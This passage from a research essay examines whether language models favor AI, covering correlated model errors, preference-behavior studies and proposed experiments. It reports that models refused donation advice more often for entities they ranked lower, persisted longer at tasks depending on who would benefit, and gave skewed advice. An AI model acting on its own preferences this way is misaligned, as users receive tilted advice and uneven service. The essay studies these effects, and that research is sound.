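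None of this shows that experts are wrong about AI's benefits or dangers, because a system can solve programming problems sooner than expected and still do less good, or less harm, than they expect.

### How many confirmations are 11 models worth?

All 11 models in the salary and degree experiments erred in favor of AI. If their errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, this would happen by chance only once in 2,048 tries. But the models learned from much of the same text and were given the same test. A flaw in the test, such as leaving out the seniority of a job, can push all 11 the same way.

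Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size. If the errors of n models have an average correlation r, together they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, 11 models are worth 1.8, and the 241 models that estimated the risk of extinction are worth 2.0. Adding similar models soon stops helping. Two independent models would both lean pro-AI by chance once in four tries.

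The correlation between models seems to vary widely with the kind of question. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) estimates how much of models' behavior is specific to one model rather than shared by all. The specific share was about 4% for which subjects the models find hard and about 97% in tests of how they act as agents. If we used the shared portion as the correlation r, 11 models would count as one independent model on the first kind of question and about eight on the second. This substitution is crude because the shares describe differences between test items, not an average tilt, but it shows why the same correction for correlation can't be assumed to fit every study.

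Because the 11 models' results are correlated, their agreement is weaker evidence that the test is sound or that untested models will lean the same way. Better evidence for either claim would come from models trained on different text, for instance mostly in another language, or from a different test with a different source of facts. The correlation matters less to a user of one of the 11 models, who gets that model's inflated salary estimate whatever the cause.

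*Strangers to Themselves* also gives a reason not to settle the question by asking models whether they are biased. A model's answers about itself predicted its behavior less well than other models' answers about themselves did. A model that denies favoring AI may only be giving the answer AI systems tend to give.

### When do stated preferences predict behavior?

A model that says AI does more good than biotechnology may or may not treat users differently as a result. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested the link between stated preferences and behavior in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), using preferences that they do not describe as being about AI. They asked five models which of two entities has the more positive impact on the world, for every possible pair from a list of 72. The paper names neither the models nor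 the kind of entity. The ranking calculated from each model's choices closely matched a ranking that the model gave directly for half of the entities, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

They then looked for the same preferences in other tasks:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Advising a lottery winner which of two entities to give $1,000 | Followed the model's ranking in all five models (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98) |
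| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | Followed it in all five (0.80 to 0.91) |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | Slightly more accurate for preferred entities in two models, the opposite in one, no clear effect in two |
| Longer tasks with software tools, again to benefit an entity | No significant effect in any model |

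The donation result is less surprising than its correlations suggest, because asking which entity does the most good is nearly the same as asking which one to give money to. In the reading test, where the preference was irrelevant to the right answer, even the model with the clearest effect scored less than one percentage point higher on its most preferred entities than on its least preferred. The test with software tools used only ten entities per model, and Slama and colleagues warn that it could have missed small effects. In a later summary, they report that models gave advice in line with their own preferences whether simulated users' priorities matched or opposed those preferences.

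Other work on effort has mixed results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that models did not perform better when success would bring about an outcome they had ranked higher. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models persisted at a task depended on who would receive the resulting donation. The tasks differ, so preferences may affect persistence but not accuracy.

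These results suggest looking for a tilt toward AI in a model's advice before looking in the quality of its work. A model that favors AI would probably show it when advising a student on a degree, but it might debug code just as well for a biotechnology firm as for an AI firm. Equally good debugging for both firms would therefore be weak evidence against a tilt. To test the link directly, researchers could repeat the donation experiment with AI and biotechnology organizations that have similar budgets and records.

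### A study that could decide the matter

Nobody has yet combined these safeguards in one study. Such a study would ask each model the same questions about AI and about at least four control subjects. The questions would cover salaries, short-term forecasts, open recommendations, attitudes, advice and bets between equally accurate predictors. With five subjects, six kinds of question, 20 wordings, five personas, 12 models and five runs of each prompt, the study would collect 180,000 short answers.

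Even that might not be enough. Suppose AI's advantage over the controls varies by 8 points (one standard deviation) between wordings, 4 between personas and 3 between models, and that the 12 models are worth four independent ones. Ignoring the small remaining noise, the standard error of the average tilt for one kind of question would be

√(8²/20 + 4²/5 + 3²/4) ≈ 2.9 points,

so the study could reliably distinguish from zero only a tilt well above 6 points. With 80 wordings and 20 personas, the standard error would fall to about 2.0. These figures are invented too, but a small pilot study could supply real ones.

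The researchers should also set aside half of the wordings until the end. A real tilt found in one half should predict the answers in the other. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check, estimating a model's underlying belief from two ways of presenting a decision and then predicting the model's actions in a third. More capable models acted more consistently, so the instability found in older models may overstate how much current models' answers vary. But a consistent tilt could still be correct, so the researchers would still need the questions with recorded answers to check whether the model was wrong.

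Before collecting answers, researchers should state what would count against a general tilt. One reasonable rule is that the models must favor AI over every close control on most kinds of question, with all the results given equal weight. If they did so only for recommendations and salaries, that would show a tilt about careers rather than a general one.

### What training experiments could add

A study of finished models can show that a tilt exists, but its cause is harder to establish. A model may overestimate AI salaries because it learned wrong figures or because promotional writing about AI skewed its estimates upward. Researchers could separate these explanations by training matched models on text that differs only in its tone about AI.

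The existing experiments removed or added whole documents, so they changed what the models knew as well as the tone of what they read. A cleaner experiment would rewrite the documents to change their tone while keeping the facts, including every salary and graduation figure. One model would train on the original text, another on a version with the praise of AI toned down, a third on a version with the alarm toned down, and a fourth on a version with both toned down. Researchers would do several training runs for each version and question the models before and after identical post-training.

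| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Less praise brings AI salary estimates closer to the record, and estimates for the controls stay put | Promotional tone, not a lack of facts, inflated the estimates |
| Less praise changes recommendations but not salary estimates | Prominence and inflated estimates have different causes |
| Less alarm lowers p(doom) but changes nothing else | Fear of catastrophe is separate from the general view of AI |
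| Either change shifts every kind of answer | The models have something close to a single attitude toward AI |
| Neither change has any effect, even before post-training | The answers come from the facts, from other text or from the test itself |
| The versions differ before post-training but not after it | Post-training overrides what the models absorbed |

The first of these results would best distinguish a tilt from a correct answer, because it would show that the error shrinks when the facts stay the same and only the tone changes. A null result would be harder to interpret. The models would have to be small to keep the cost down, and a small model may estimate salaries too poorly for tone to make a measurable difference.

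A cheaper experiment could start from one pretrained model and vary only the character it learns to play in post-training. Researchers would train one version to be an AI assistant and another to be a human reference librarian, using the same example conversations except for references to the speaker's identity. If only the AI assistant favored AI, the tilt would come from the character's identity. If both favored it equally, researchers would have to look for the cause in the pretraining text or the shared example conversations.
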